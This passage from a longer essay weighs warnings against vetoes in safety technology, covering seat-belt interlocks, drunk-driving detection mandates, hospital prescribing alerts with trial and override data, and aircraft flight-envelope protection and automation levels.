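The limit on buzzers lasted for decades. It was still in the U.S. Code (2009), but a 2012 amendment removed it. The U.S. Code's present text, *Nonuse of safety belts*, allows NHTSA to require a longer warning but still bars it from requiring a belt interlock.

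### Gentler devices

Carmakers had meanwhile found a middle course. Ford Motor Company's BeltMinder, introduced on some model year 2000 cars, starts to chime about a minute into an unbelted drive. It sounds for six seconds, pauses for thirty, and repeats this for up to five minutes. The Transportation Research Board cites a study at two locations in Oklahoma in which belt use was five percentage points higher among drivers of cars with the BeltMinder than among drivers of similar Fords without it. NHTSA estimated at the time that each extra point of belt use saved about 250 lives a year. On that estimate, the same gain nationwide would have saved about 1,250 lives a year, although two locations in Oklahoma are weak evidence for a national figure.

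NHTSA also interviewed motorists about interlocks that would let the engine start but block the gearshift or the radio. More than 85% thought the gearshift version would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. Among committed non-wearers, 71% rejected it. The Transportation Research Board suggested that engineers could remove many old objections by letting people start the engine, reverse and perhaps drive slowly without a belt. It still advised against interlocks for the general public, and would consider them only for high-risk groups such as teenagers and drunk drivers.

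The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, later tested a gearshift interlock on 32 people in Maryland who had recently been cited for not wearing a seat belt. The institute compared the device with an audible reminder and concluded that interlocks could increase belt use if they were reintroduced, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. But these drivers had volunteered, so the trial does not show how people would react to an interlock they had not agreed to.

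### Three tests and the last word

In *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology*, the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey (2006) uses the 1974 interlock to ask when a machine may push people into behaving as somebody else wants. He puts much gentler devices in the same class, such as the heavy weight on a hotel key that gets guests to leave the key at the desk. He proposes three tests.

The first concerns freedom. Following Isaiah Berlin, Brey distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference, from positive freedom, being one's own master. He would allow a device to reduce negative freedom if it serves a greater good and less coercive means have failed, but not if it violates basic rights such as freedom of movement. Most drivers hating a device does not settle whether it is justified. He thinks machines threaten positive freedom only when they begin to set people's larger goals,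 for example by deciding where they go, which the interlock did not do.

This test is looser than the argument from consent. Brey weighs benefits against liberty without asking who benefits, so a large enough gain to the driver could justify stopping the driver, which would be hard paternalism. His own example of a justified restriction is a speed limiter that protects the environment. Mill would have had less reason to object to that, because the gain goes to other people.

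The second test is democratic control. Brey wants steering devices to be designed through a process like lawmaking, in which people with different interests are heard and non-experts can understand what the device will do. The interlock did badly on this test. It came from a standard that NHTSA had set as a stopgap, supported by one rental-car study, and not from a federal law, as Brey describes it.

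The third issue is responsibility. If a car takes over the brakes in a skid and somebody dies, the driver can blame the car and the manufacturer can blame the driver. Brey wants everyone involved to know who is responsible in such cases before the device goes into use. The 1974 cars raised a similar question. If an interlock failed and the driver couldn't get a sick child to hospital, the fault might lie with the carmaker, the agency that required the interlock, or the owner who had put off the repair.

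Spiekermann and Pallas (2006), in *Technology paternalism*, named the general problem. They described a future in which computers are built into everything and people may be subject to machines that act on their own. They proposed, among other things, a general right to the last word, by which a person could always overrule the machine. Nova (2008), in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, reports that their idea of paternalism is wide enough to include a car that merely beeps at an unbelted driver. The BigBrotherAwards' *Technology Paternalism* (2024), which gave the trend one of Germany's mock prizes, complained that the alarm on a new high-speed train startles passengers who do not intend to get on or off.

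A right to the last word separates the beep from the interlock more cleanly than the word "paternalism" does. A driver can carry on through a beep. But as a rule for every machine it would be too strong, because it would give the last word to a man who has drunk a bottle of whisky and wants to drive home past a school. (Airlines and aircraft makers have argued over the same right for pilots, who have much less time to use it.)

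### Whether a vote can stand in for consent

Nobody asked each driver in 1973 for permission. Could an elected legislature have given it for them? That matters only to the extent that riding unbelted endangers the rider alone, and it also affects other people. The Transportation Research Board estimates that not buckling up costs the United States $26 billion a year in medical care, lost productivity and other losses, and other people pay part of that. It also cites a Japanese study in which belted people in front were nearly five times as likely to die if the passengers behind them were unbelted, because the crash threw those passengers into the front seats. The interlock did not cover the back seats, so it stopped people who mainly endangered themselves but not the passengers who endangered others.

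A vote cannot substitute for the consent of a driver alone in a car, because a legislature binds the people who voted against it as firmly as those who voted for it. Buying the car doesn't show much consent either, since in the autumn of 1973 a buyer who disliked interlocks could find hardly any new car without one. The buyer agreed to the kind of terms that Singh complains about in computing, which are complicated and not negotiable. Passengers, borrowers and later owners had not agreed to anything.

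A vote can provide other things: public argument, a rule that applies equally to everyone, and a way to repeal the rule. Conly relies on these when she defends bans that an elected government can repeal, and the interlock supports her to some extent, since the public took only fourteen months to end it. But it is a strange precedent for her because elected representatives had not chosen the device. The House later voted by about seven to one to get rid of it, which anyone who treats a vote as consent should treat as a refusal.

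The vote also overruled some people, since 36% of the drivers in Westefeld and Phillips's survey had a favourable view of the interlock. They lost very little, because they could still put on a belt every morning. A majority needs a much better justification for imposing a veto than for lifting one, because only imposing it takes away the minority's choice.

Ten years later, legislatures began to require people to wear belts, and those laws lasted. New York passed the first in 1984, and 42 states had one by 1992. Belt use rose from 14% to 62% over the same period. A fine is not a veto in the sense used here, because the unbelted driver can still drive away and risk the ticket, and the police officer who writes it can listen to an explanation. Mill would still find the laws as objectionable as the interlock, since both compel people to wear belts. The public had not wanted such laws. In a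 1978 survey, people preferred automatic crash protection to forced belt use, whether by interlock or by law, by two to one. They may have put up with the laws because fines are easier to live with than machines, or because belts had become more comfortable and familiar.

### Drivers who endanger other people

Most of this difficulty does not arise with drunk driving. A drunk driver puts passengers, other motorists and pedestrians at risk, and is less able than usual to judge how much. Premise 4 fails for both reasons, so the argument from consent is no objection to stopping the driver. According to the Star-Telegram, NHTSA counted 11,904 deaths from impaired driving in 2024.

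Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act orders NHTSA to write a safety standard for new passenger vehicles. As The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* explains, the standard must require systems that detect impairment passively, without requiring the driver to take a test. The systems may measure blood alcohol or monitor the person's driving, and they must prevent or limit the use of the car if they detect impairment. Critics call this a kill switch, but Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, reject the label. Hughes adds that the government will not turn off anybody's car remotely.

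The law first gave NHTSA three years to set a standard, as Carscoops notes. NHTSA gets more time if no standard can yet meet the ordinary legal requirements, but it must then tell Congress every year why there is still no standard, according to its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024). In January 2026 the House rejected an attempt by some of its members to block funding for the mandate.

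NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, opens by describing drunk driving as a leading cause of death on the roads. But the agency did not think the technology was ready. Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the mandate, quotes NHTSA as calling the error rate around the legal alcohol limit "unacceptably high". The agency also distinguished between keeping a parked car from moving and interfering with one already on the road, because a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new danger.

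According to the same article, NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by late October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists the agency's projects as of November, including tyres and the lamps on automated vehicles but nothing on impaired drivers.

### How often the car would be right

The sober people whom such a system stops by mistake have the strongest complaint. They are competent, they threaten nobody more than any other driver does, and they lose their journey for the sake of catching somebody else. How many there will be depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of impaired drivers whom the system stops. Specificity is the share of sober drivers whom it lets go. Prevalence is the share of all trips on which the driver is impaired. The positive predictive value, the share of stops that are correct, is then:

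PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If drivers are impaired on 1% of trips, a million trips include 10,000 impaired ones and 990,000 sober ones. A detector with 99.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would stop 9,990 impaired drivers and 990 sober ones, so 91% of its stops would be correct. If both rates were 95%, it would stop 9,500 impaired drivers and 49,500 sober ones, and only 16% of its stops would be correct.

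The 1% is only an assumption, and the true share will differ between a Monday morning and a Saturday night.

| Share of drivers impaired | Correct stops at 99.9% | Correct stops at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 68% |
| 1% | 91% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2% |

According to Blaze Media, NHTSA estimates that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year, and that even an alcohol-detection system with 99.9% accuracy could err millions or tens of millions of times. An error rate of 0.1% across all those trips would produce 227 million errors. NHTSA's estimate may be lower because it leaves out trips on which the driver's blood alcohol is nowhere near the limit, where a mistake is less likely.

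These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many sober trips the system would stop for each death it prevented. Suppose it worked on all 227 billion trips, the drivers it stopped stayed off the road, and deaths fell in proportion. It would then stop about 19,000 sober trips per death prevented at 99.9%, and about a million at 95%. If each of those stops wasted an hour, saving a life would take a little over two years of people's time at 99.9% and 114 years at 95%, which is longer than almost anyone lives. The estimate leaves out prevented injuries, which would favour the system, and urgent journeys, which would count against it. Even so, it makes NHTSA's caution look reasonable, because a veto would probably be worth having at 99.9% but not at 95%.

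A warning would avoid most of these problems, because a sober driver could dismiss it in a second. (Hospitals make the same trade-off when they decide which drug alerts a doctor may dismiss.) But warnings work poorly for alcohol, because the drivers who most need them are the least able to weigh them.

The predictive value improves if the device goes only into the cars of people likely to offend. More than 30 states already use alcohol interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving, according to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*, and some are now doing the same for speeding. In Virginia, a judge can order a convicted driver to install a device that holds the car to the speed limit, usually for six months. Maryland has a similar law, which one supporter calls an alternative to losing the licence.

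A convicted drunk driver's choice between an alcohol interlock and losing their licence is closer to valid consent than it sounds. The state could take the licence away anyway, so offering the device leaves the driver better off. The choice also follows a hearing about a particular person, like the tribunal Feinberg wanted for the man with the axe. Mill accepted a special restriction on anyone a court had once convicted of violence while drunk. Most drivers are sober and have had no such hearing.

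### Speed limits and emergency braking

The European Union is less strict with ordinary drivers. Since July 2024 every new car there must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads the limit from signs or a map and warns the driver when the car exceeds it, for example with a sound or by pushing the accelerator back against the driver's foot. The driver can press harder and go faster, or switch the system off until the next start. Brey mentions an accelerator that pushes back to save fuel as a mild case of steering behaviour.

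Speeding endangers other people, so the argument from consent would have allowed the EU to go much further and impose a firm limit. But a car can misread a sign or pick up the limit for a parallel road, and a driver who is overtaking may need to accelerate to get out of danger. When a system is often wrong and the driver can see what it has missed, letting the driver override it protects other people as well as the driver.

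Automatic emergency braking stops or slows the car without asking the driver, when a collision is about to happen and the driver has not reacted. This is a takeover, but it is easier to justify than the seat-belt interlock, which only kept a parked car from starting. The driver has not decided to hit the car in front, so the braking overrules no decision, and a warning would come too late to work. Mill gave the same reasons for seizing a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. The braking also lasts only moments, after which the driver regains control.

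Its weak point is the one Brey raised about skids. If the car brakes hard for a shadow and a lorry hits it from behind, the driver did not choose to stop and had no chance to refuse, so a general right to overrule the car could not have been used in time.

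## Hospital drug orders: alerts that advise and alerts that stop

A seat-belt interlock stops drivers for their own good, whereas prescribing software stops doctors to protect their patients. The doctor's consent therefore matters little in choosing between a warning and a veto, but the patient's may still matter a lot. The evidence is also better for hospitals than for cars, because researchers have tested something close to a veto in a randomized trial in hospitals.

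Most hospital doctors now order drugs on a computer, which checks each order against the patient's record for allergies, other medicines, kidney function and dose. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US government's healthcare research agency, describes how quickly these systems spread. A 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, and later rules required them to keep the drug-interaction and allergy checks switched on to receive the money. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of US acute-care hospitals with certified records rose from 59% to 97%. Hospitals built many of the early systems for their own patients, but most now buy their alerts from vendors, who tailor them less to local needs.

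### Soft stops and hard stops

A doctor might order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a woman on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. A soft stop shows the doctor a message, and he can usually go ahead after acknowledging it. A hard stop blocks the order. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, also count as a hard stop a block that lifts after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. Such a block is a veto if the pharmacist has to agree, but a warning with a laborious override if the doctor only has to call the pharmacist.

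*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" more broadly, for any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. This includes an alert that lets a doctor continue once he ticks a box to say that he is complying with the law. A study's finding that hard stops work may therefore apply to warnings, vetoes or a mixture of the two.

A soft stop can also block an order by accident. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three heart wards in London. One alert appeared with every medicine until somebody filled in a form on the patient's risk of blood clots or pressed an override button and gave a reason. One doctor recalled entering many drugs and forgetting to press the button for one of them, potassium.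 He found out when a colleague asked why nobody had prescribed it.

Outside pressure can also make a warning work like a veto. NarxCare, a US system, searches a patient's medication history for signs of opioid addiction. That history can include painkillers the patient bought for a pet. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reports that doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises get labelled as overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution. The software lets them write the prescription, but few would dare to do it often.

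### The doctor, the patient and the hospital

A doctor who orders two drugs that interact badly risks the patient's life, not his own, so premise 4 of the argument from consent fails for him. He may find a block insulting or stupid, but he cannot call it paternalism if its purpose is to protect the patient. He has also agreed to work under the hospital's rules. The hospital can require a pharmacist's agreement for certain orders without asking the doctor's permission each time, just as a company can require two signatures on a large cheque without asking its employees.

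The patient has a much better claim. Suppose the woman on warfarin has had the same infection three times and only this antibiotic has cleared it. Her doctor has explained the bleeding risk, and she wants the drug with extra blood tests. She has made an informed and voluntary decision about a risk to herself. A hard stop overrules her, although she never sees the alert, and she can't get the antibiotic without a prescription.

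But if the doctor dismisses a soft stop and never mentions bleeding to her, she agrees to take the antibiotic without being told the main danger. The warning let the doctor take a risk with her body that she didn't know about, so a veto would have protected her consent better.

When a clinician overrides an alert, hospital software seldom records whether the patient knew about the risk and accepted it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists the reasons clinicians give for overriding allergy, interaction and dose alerts. The most common are that the clinician will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Others are that the benefit outweighs the risk, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the physician is aware. The list does not include the patient's informed acceptance of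 the risk. Adding that reason to the menu would take very little work. Some doctors would tick it without asking the patient, but they would then be putting a false statement in a medical record.

A patient can permit a doctor to expose her to a risk, but she can't oblige him to prescribe something he thinks is bad medicine. Many patients in intensive care can't consent when a drug is ordered, so other people have to judge what is best for them.

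Hospitals sometimes have their own reasons for an alert. Two of the London prescribers mentioned that their hospital received money for completing the clot-risk forms. Many systems also have formulary alerts, which steer doctors towards the drugs the hospital prefers to stock. A hospital may have good reason to save money, since other patients need it, but it can't defend a formulary block as protection for the patient whose treatment it changes. Nor can it consent to a risk on that patient's behalf merely because it employs the doctor.

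North Carolina's STOP Act limits opioid prescriptions, and hospitals changed their software to enforce it. One administrator told the researchers that the alerts were there so doctors "cannot prescribe for more than that." As with seat belts, the legislature's vote does not mean that a patient in pain has consented. But the state has a better case here than it had with seat belts, because leftover opioids can reach other people.

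### Two trials in Philadelphia

Brian Strom, then head of biostatistics and epidemiology at the University of Pennsylvania, thought doctors ignored alerts because they had seen so many. He considered the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole one of very few shown to matter, so he and his colleagues gave it a stronger alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

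Between August 2006 and February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to this alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Both hospitals used a commercial ordering system, which Strom told HealthExec he wanted to test (*CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*). The researchers wanted clinicians not to reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert, and that was the result after 111 of 194 alerts with the near-hard stop (57%), compared with 20 of 148 with usual practice (14%).

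The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first refused to approve the study because it thought the new alert was so obviously effective that leaving the other patients with the pharmacist would be unethical.

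At the usual-practice rate, clinicians would have dropped the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the near-hard stop accounted for roughly 85 more dropped orders. The four known delays amount to about one for every 21 extra orders stopped. If most of the other 81 orders were dangerous, the trade-off was worthwhile. But the trial measured orders, not bleeding, so nobody knows how many were dangerous. Under the ten-minute measure, it would also count as a success if a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed.

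The companion trial tested a weaker alert on a different pair, warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with a commercial one that they could ignore. About a quarter of alerts had the desired effect in each group, so requiring an answer made no measurable difference. The two trials used different drugs and different comparison groups, so they don't establish that an alert needs an inconvenient override to change what doctors do. The London researchers also cite contrary evidence from a study by Scott and colleagues, in which prescribers made errors 3.6 times as often when their alerts required no action.

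Powers and colleagues' 2018 review is broadly favourable to hard stops, which did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them directly. The review also found that some hard stops delayed care and that some clinicians avoided the blocked route, much as drivers unplugged the interlock.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large review of alerts of every kind. Of its 69 studies, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Randomized trials found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Only ten or eleven studies (the paper gives both figures) looked at what happened to patients, and seven of them found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay. The review counts the near-hard stop as a success for prescribing but as no benefit for patients,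 which seems right.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right to

Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Readers can conclude little from this figure alone, because a doctor is right to ignore a false alarm. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. AHRQ likewise found that the positive predictive value of alerts varied tenfold and was higher when the software used data about the particular patient.

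These judgements are limited because the reviewers, often pharmacists, worked from charts and written criteria after the event. Their very close agreement shows only that they applied the criteria in the same way. The five studies that checked for harm all reported that inappropriate overrides led to more injuries from drugs. So some overrides hurt people, even though most may be sound.

Many false alarms come from poor records. Some of the London prescribers complained that colleagues entered the prescription date as the review date, which set off the review alert far too early. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates can exceed 90%, and that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians also miss the alerts that matter.

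Better-designed alerts perform better. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024) reports a pilot trial of alerts for newer anticlotting drugs, in which incomplete data caused false alarms in only 16 of 243 cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, which is low for this field.

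In 845 of those 882, the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken one and about 4% when the patient had not. Clicking through by reflex would not have produced that difference, so they apparently had a reason. They may still have been wrong, since taking a drug once without harm does not make it safe.

Who receives the alert also matters. On London ward rounds, senior doctors made most of the decisions while juniors typed in the orders, so the person deciding often didn't see the alert. Prescribers overrode 45 of 56 alerts during ward rounds and 32 of 63 at other times. Several said they had no time to complete the clot-risk form before the round moved to the next bed. A hard stop during the round would have held up a junior who had no authority to change the decision. Showing the alert to the senior doctor, or moving it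 to the afternoon, when juniors do the forms, might have worked without blocking anybody.

### When a veto does more good than harm

A hospital deciding between a soft stop and a stricter one can compare the expected results. Let *p* be the share of flagged orders that are mistaken, *h* the harm of a mistaken order, and *c* the cost of stopping a sound one. The stricter design catches some extra proportion of the mistaken orders, *m*, and also blocks some extra proportion of the sound ones, *s*. It has the better expected outcome when:

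*p* × *h* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *s*

In the warfarin trial, the near-hard stop added 43.7 percentage points to the share of orders that clinicians dropped. The trial did not test whether they dropped mistaken and sound orders equally often. If they did, *m* and *s* are both 0.437 and cancel out, so the veto is better than the warning when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *h*). This rule has the same form as the sliding scale for competence, with the harm of a delay in place of the wrong of overruling someone.

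Suppose stopping a sound order does one unit of harm and a mistaken order does ten. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. If 100 of 1,000 flagged orders are mistaken, the stricter alert stops about 44 more mistaken orders and 393 more sound ones. It prevents about 440 units of harm and causes 393, so it is just worth having. If only 50 are mistaken, it prevents about 220 units and causes 415.

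The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the stricter alert stops the same share of mistaken and sound orders. A good override should be easier to use for a doctor with a good reason. If the stricter alert stopped an extra 50% of mistaken orders but only an extra 25% of sound ones, the threshold would fall to 1/21. A merely tedious override might stop a larger share of sound orders than of mistaken ones, if careful doctors gave up and reckless ones pushed on. With the two percentages swapped, the threshold would rise to 1/6.

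Hospitals rarely know *p*, but they can estimate how many overrides are mistaken, which is more useful. This is because a soft stop already catches the orders that doctors drop when they see a message, and a hard stop adds only the ones they would have pushed through. The review by Poly and colleagues includes figures from Nanji and colleagues, who studied a teaching hospital. The last column below, calculated from those figures, gives the ratio of *h* to *c* at which a hard stop breaks even, if it stops sound and mistaken overrides equally often.

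| Alert | Overrides judged appropriate | Overrides judged inappropriate | How many times worse a mistaken order must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 62% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Allergy | 96.5% | 3.5% | 28 |
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 2% | 49 |

On these figures, a hard stop looks sensible for serious interactions but a nuisance for duplicate drugs. For allergies, the case for a hard stop depends on the reaction. Giving a drug that may close a patient's throat is easily 28 times worse than a short delay, but giving one that once caused a mild rash is not. The table is a poor guide to other hospitals, since others in the same review had very different rates for the same kinds of alert.

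The harm from delay, *c*, varies just as much. Waiting an hour for a pharmacist hardly matters for a long-term medicine, but it could be disastrous for a patient with a spreading infection. A hospital could avoid some of this harm by allowing the first dose and holding the second until a pharmacist has reviewed the order, at least where the danger comes from taking two drugs together for days.

The formula leaves out any wrong done by overruling someone, which we can call *w*. This wrong is probably small for the doctor, but it may be large for a patient who has knowingly accepted the risk, and she suffers it whether her choice was sound or foolish. If every order the block stops belongs to a patient like her, then with equal stopping, the veto is better only when *p* is greater than (*c* + *w*) / (*c* + *h*). If *w* equals *c* and *h* is still ten times *c*, the threshold doubles to 2/11.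 If *w* is as large as *h*, the threshold reaches 100%, so no share of mistakes could justify the block. This is Feinberg's view of a competent person's own risks, expressed in numbers. But when nobody has told the patient about the danger, *w* is zero and the original formula applies.

AHRQ warns that the net benefit of these systems is hard to estimate because their benefits and harms have mostly been measured in different studies. Any hospital that puts numbers into the formula is to some extent combining figures from different places, so it should measure both benefits and harms in its own wards before making an alert stricter.

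### Whether expertise earns a right to override

Doctors often say that their training entitles them to the last word. The walker at the bridge needs no such training to have the right to cross, because the life he risks is his own. Doctors are deciding about another person's body, so their right to override an alert depends on how well they use that right.

Evidence can therefore take away doctors' right to override an alert. At Nanji and colleagues' hospital, doctors had earned that right for allergy alerts. They had a weaker claim to it for drug interaction alerts, where reviewers thought more than a third of the overrides were wrong. A hospital could also check each doctor's overrides, though one doctor may see too few serious alerts to be judged fairly.

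The best argument for letting doctors override an alert is that they may know something the software doesn't take into account. The patient may have tolerated the drug for years, or the record may list an allergy that she never had. A block with no override makes sense only if no patient could ever have a good reason for the order. Although Strom thought warfarin and the antibiotic among the most dangerous pairs, they don't meet that condition, because some patients with HIV need both. About 300 patients a year were receiving the pair at the two Philadelphia hospitals.

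Expertise does not prevent slips. Clement McDonald, a pioneer of medical computing quoted by AHRQ, wrote in 1976 that many medical errors come from limits in how people process information rather than from gaps in a doctor's knowledge. A specialist who forgets that his patient is on warfarin has not weighed the risk of bleeding and accepted it. He is like Mill's walker absorbed in a letter, and a message may be all he needs. If he dismisses the message by habit, he still has not made a decision, so his expertise is no reason to respect the click.

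A pharmacist can often tell the two kinds of doctor apart by asking why the patient needs both drugs. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals went back to this method, and a pharmacist now calls when a doctor orders the pair. The call is rather like a two-minute version of Feinberg's tribunal. Such calls were also the usual practice in the trial, where they changed few orders. Perhaps the pharmacists were too deferential, or perhaps many of the doctors had good answers. The trial could not show which, and the two explanations support opposite conclusions about whether the hospitals should have kept the stricter alert.

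### How decision support can weaken the judgement it relies on

Buijsman and colleagues argue that software changes the doctor's skill, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. They focus on autonomy within a field of expertise, which requires skilled judgement and values that are really the person's own. Decision support can damage that skill in two ways.

People use a familiar tool without thinking about it until they notice a sign that it is going wrong, as when a radiologist sees that a patient moved during a scan. AI systems often give no such sign, so at the moment of decision the user has only a general idea of how reliable the system is and cannot tell when to trust it. Some people rely on it too much and others too little.

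The other happens over years. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors lost confidence in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems, and in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at auditing than others with similar experience. An expert who has lost both practice and confidence will be slow to overrule the machine, even when she should. Buijsman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors in the direction of its bias after the researchers removed it.

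This creates a problem for any hospital that grants overrides according to skill. If doctors override badly, the hospital adds hard stops. The doctors then get less practice at judging drug interactions and override even worse, so the hospital has reason to add more stops. Each addition looks reasonable given the current override figures, but those figures are partly a result of the earlier stops.

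Buijsman and colleagues partly accept that losing a skill does not matter much if the person and the tool together do better than the person did alone. Nobody can remember every interaction between thousands of drugs, and a doctor who leaves that to a computer has more attention for the patient. But this argument is weaker when the doctor is still supposed to catch the computer's mistakes, because she then needs the knowledge she has stopped using.

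Much of their evidence concerns software that proposes an answer for a person to check, and it fits drug alerts less well. A drug alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen the drug, so she still does the thinking first. This is close to the division of labour that Buijsman and colleagues recommend, in which the person and the system work independently. Their example is a breast cancer screening trial by Dembrower and colleagues, in which one radiologist and one AI system each examined the scans, and a flag from either sent the patient for further tests. The radiologist kept in practice because she never saw the AI system's answer. A prescribing system that filled in the drug and dose for the doctor to approve would lose this advantage, even if it never blocked an order.

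Buijsman and colleagues also recommend "defeaters", signals that give the user a reason to doubt the system. A drug alert could show that the allergy in the record is fifteen years old and that nobody has confirmed it, or that the patient's weight is missing, so the dose limit is a guess. In NarxCare, a note that a vet had prescribed the painkillers would do the same. Buijsman and colleagues admit that nobody has yet properly tested whether such signals improve decisions. If they do, a doctor facing a soft stop would know better when to override it, and a pharmacist deciding whether to lift a hard stop would have evidence besides the doctor's word.

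## Aircraft: who has the last word when there is no time to ask

A doctor who disagrees with a hard stop can call a pharmacist, but a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall may have only seconds. The designers therefore have to decide years earlier whether the pilot can override the computer. Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, made different choices.

### Limits that a pilot can and cannot push through

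An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. If the wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack), they stall and lose much of their lift. If the aircraft pulls out of a dive too sharply, its structure may break. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. These computers can also keep the aircraft inside a set envelope whatever the pilot does. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report from the early years of fly-by-wire airliners, calls this envelope protection.

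Airbus brought hard limits to airliners with the A320 in 1988. In normal operation its computers stop the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, or from pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) with the flaps up, however hard the pilot pulls. They also cap the angle of attack just short of a stall. Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has soft limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank the control wheel pushes back, and near a stall the control column becomes heavier, but a pilot who uses enough force can go further. A soft limit is a warning that the pilot feels through the controls, while a hard limit is a veto. An Airbus crew can remove the protection by switching off some of the computers, but in an emergency they may not have the time or knowledge to do so.

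Airbus argues that a hard limit helps the pilot. If a mountain appears ahead, he can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can manage. Without the limit, he would have to judge how close he was to a stall, and might pull too little or too much. Boeing argues that the pilot should have final authority, because no designer can foresee every emergency.

A 1985 accident supports arguments for both soft and hard limits. A China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew's recovery put about 5 g on the aircraft, twice what Boeing had designed it to take. They landed in San Francisco with a damaged tail. Supporters of soft limits often cite the accident because a 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery. But Billings lists it among those in which automation reached its limits and either gave no warning or gave one the crew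 missed. After an engine lost power, the autopilot had difficulty holding the aircraft level, and a computer that limited bank might have kept it from rolling over.

A hard limit also protects only against the dangers its designers chose to measure. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The aircraft's protections did not stop him, because a steady descent, even towards a mountain, is well inside the flight envelope.

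Engineers are now applying hard limits to AI pilots. According to Aerospace America, test pilots in an experimental jet tried and failed to exceed limits on altitude, g and location set by a system called Guardrails. In 2025 its developer, 3Laws Robotics, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School began testing it on an AI pilot in simulation. Engineers need the AI pilot's consent to those limits only if an AI system has choices of its own that people ought to respect.

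### Scales on which the human holds the veto

Engineers usually discuss such choices using a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. The table condenses the version popularized by *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
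|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decide and act alone |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one | Choose any of them, or none |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Withhold approval |
| 6 | Acts on its suggestion after a limited time | Veto it before the time runs out |
| 7–9 | Acts, and reports afterwards always, on request, or when its program selects the report | React afterwards, at best |
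| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

In this literature the veto usually belongs to the human. The computer proposes an action and the person can stop it, whereas a seat-belt interlock or a hard stop in a hospital lets the machine stop the person. Envelope protection fits the scale badly for the same reason. An Airbus pilot flying by hand is near level 1 until he reaches a limit, when the computers suddenly operate at level 10. Critics also object that the scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. Airbus disputes this, saying that a hard limit lets pilots use all of the aircraft's performance. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

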